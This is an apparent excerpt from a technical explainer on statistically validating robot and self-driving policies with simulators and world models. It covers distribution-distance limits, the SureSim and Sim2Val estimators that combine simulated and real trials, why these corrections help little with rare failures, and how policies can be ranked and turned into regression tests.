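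Two distributions can have the same averages and covariances and still have a total variation distance of 1, the largest possible. For example, a fair coin that gives −1 or 1 has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, as does a standard bell curve, so a score based on averages and covariances would show no difference between them. Rare scenes also barely affect an average. If a scene that makes up one image in 10,000 disappears, the average moves by about one ten-thousandth of the difference between that scene and the others.

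The Fréchet score is the squared Wasserstein distance between bell curves fitted to the two sets of numbers. Wasserstein distances measure how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, calculate how common a rare event could be if the true distribution lies within a Wasserstein distance δ of the assumed one.

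An event above 4.75 on a standard bell curve has a probability of about one in a million, but with δ at only 0.1, Ahn and colleagues' formula gives a worst case of about one in 300. The worst case is this high because δ allows 0.3 per cent of the values to move by an average of about 1.7 standard deviations if the rest stay where they are. They also prove that as the threshold r rises, the worst case shrinks no faster than about δ²/r², while the assumed probability falls exponentially, so a small distance guarantees less when the failure is rarer.

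A program trained to tell real images from generated ones can show that d is large, but not that it is small. With equal numbers of each, the best possible detector is right with probability (1 + d)/2, so if a detector's true accuracy is 90 per cent, d is at least 0.8. If a detector does no better than chance, a better one might still succeed. Even a large d may reflect only a faint texture that does not affect the tested system.

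### Combining simulated runs with real ones

Testers can avoid estimating d by measuring the simulator's error directly. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method called SureSim that combines many simulated trials with a few real ones:

1. Draw a large number of test situations at random, such as an object and its starting position.
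2. Run the policy on all of them in simulation, and record a score f between 0 and 1 for each.
3. Choose n of the situations at random, repeat them on the real robot and record the real scores, Y.
4. Average the differences between real and simulated scores, and add the result to the average simulated score.

If N situations have only a simulated result, the estimate is

(1/n) × sum of (Yᵢ − fᵢ) over the n pairs + (1/(n + N)) × sum of fⱼ over all n + N situations

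The first term, called the rectifier, corrects the simulator's average error. In one experiment, the paired trials had an average real score of 0.246 and an average simulated score of 0.188, so the rectifier was 0.058. The average over all the simulated trials was about 0.175, and adding the rectifier gives an estimate of 0.233. If both sets of situations come from the same distribution, the estimate is right on average no matter how biased the simulator is, although a poor simulator makes it less precise.

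SureSim also gives a confidence interval that is valid for small samples. For every possible value m of the true average, a program simulates some bets that the results will tend to lie above m and others that they will tend to lie below it. If m is correct, the bets are fair, and fair bets have at most a 10 per cent chance of ever multiplying the stake by ten. The program rejects each m for which the bets do so, and the remaining values form a 90 per cent interval.

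Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the average interval width for a diffusion policy shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim needed more than 25 per cent fewer hardware tests to reach that precision than testing without simulation would have. For a general-purpose policy called π0, the reduction was more than 20 per cent. The extra simulated objects came from collections of 3D models rather than the same set as the real ones, so the requirement of a common distribution held only approximately.

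Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, analyse a similar estimator for driving and walking robots. It multiplies the simulated scores by a factor chosen to reduce the variance. With n paired trials and k simulated ones, the variance is

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × variance of the real scores

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores in the same situation. However many simulations a tester runs, they can replace at most a fraction ρ² of the real trials. The correlations in the two successful SureSim experiments were about 0.7 and 0.59, which would allow savings of 49 and 35 per cent. SureSim saved less, partly because its guarantee for small samples requires wider intervals. In some of Badithela and colleagues' tests, intervals from Luo's method missed the true average more often than they should have.

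*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of estimator as SureSim and reconstructs its scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small translucent blobs. A video world model could also replace the simulator, since the calculation uses only the simulator's scores. Badithela and colleagues suggest this as future work.

### Why the correction does little for rare failures

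SureSim did not help in a third experiment, where π0 had an average real score of 98.3 per cent. The correlation between real and simulated scores was about −0.05. The real scores had a variance of 0.014, but the differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029, so adding the simulator made the estimate less precise. When almost every real trial succeeds, there is little variation for a simulator to predict, and its errors add noise.

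The error rates that Li and colleagues measured for their world model, DreamTrue, show how quickly the benefit could disappear. It showed 12 of 144 failures as successes and 11 of 96 successes as failures. If these rates stayed the same for policies that fail less often, Luo's formula would give these limits:

| Real failure rate | Correlation between real and generated outcomes | Largest possible saving in real trials |
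|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.80 | 64% |
| 5% | 0.48 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.6% |
| One in a million | 0.003 | 0.0006% |

A lower false-alarm rate would help, but only the paired real trials can reveal failures that the world model always shows as successes. The 3/n bound therefore applies again, with n as the number of real trials. If 60 real trials all succeed, a kind of failure that the simulator never shows could still occur in up to 5 per cent of attempts, however many simulations are run. Luo and colleagues say that rare, extreme outcomes and known ways of failing are critical to validation but not the focus of their method.

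Testers can stage a known hazard to estimate how often it makes the car fail. If the car passes 300 real tests with the hazard, it fails in at most 1 per cent of such encounters. If driving records show that the hazard occurs in one drive in 10,000, the hazard adds at most one failure per million drives. This calculation holds only if the staged tests are typical of encounters on the road, and it leaves out hazards that nobody has identified.

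### Uses that do not need a failure rate

A developer choosing between two versions of a system needs to know which is better, not how often each fails. Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.937 between DreamTrue's predictions and a conventional simulator's results across 24 combinations of task, policy and surroundings. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), two world models made tasks easier than they really were, but the one with extra training matched the real ranking of three policies more closely. That comparison used only five real runs per policy on each task.

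Such comparisons are more sensitive when both versions run on the same scenes with the same random seeds. Suppose only the old version fails on 12 scenes and only the new one fails on 3. Two equally good versions would produce a split this uneven about 4 per cent of the time, however many scenes both passed. This shows which version is better on generated scenes, but for rare failures the order on real scenes could still differ, because the gap between P and Q can change the difference between the two failure rates by as much as 2d.

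The mix of failures in generated tests can also help engineers decide which fault to work on first, once they have ruled out false failures. *PlayWorld* (2026) compares the kinds of failure predicted by a world model with those of real robots, using 50 generated and 20 real runs per policy. The predicted mix broadly matched the real one.

Warner and colleagues looked for patterns in the noise that made the truck crash. They used principal component analysis, which finds the main ways a set of sequences varies, and sorted 300 of AST's failures into three groups. Errors in the car's distance ahead mattered more than errors in its sideways position. They also checked whether the truck could have avoided the nine collisions that DiFS found. Avoiding four of them would have required harder braking than the truck could manage, but the planner should have prevented the other five.

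Each confirmed failure can then become a regression test, which developers repeat after every change to check that the fault has not returned. The test should store the scene, the random seeds and the disturbances. In a closed loop, the new version may move differently, so a disturbance timed for the old version can miss. Running small variations of the test helps. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in point 5 metres either way, the trained AST search still caused a collision in all 100 runs at each new distance.

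If the system behaves randomly, one pass is not enough to show that a failure has been fixed. A scene that used to fail half the time would pass five runs in a row only 3 per cent of the time if its failure rate had not changed, so five passes are good evidence that the rate has fallen. Developers should keep some of these scenes out of training so that the tests stay informative.
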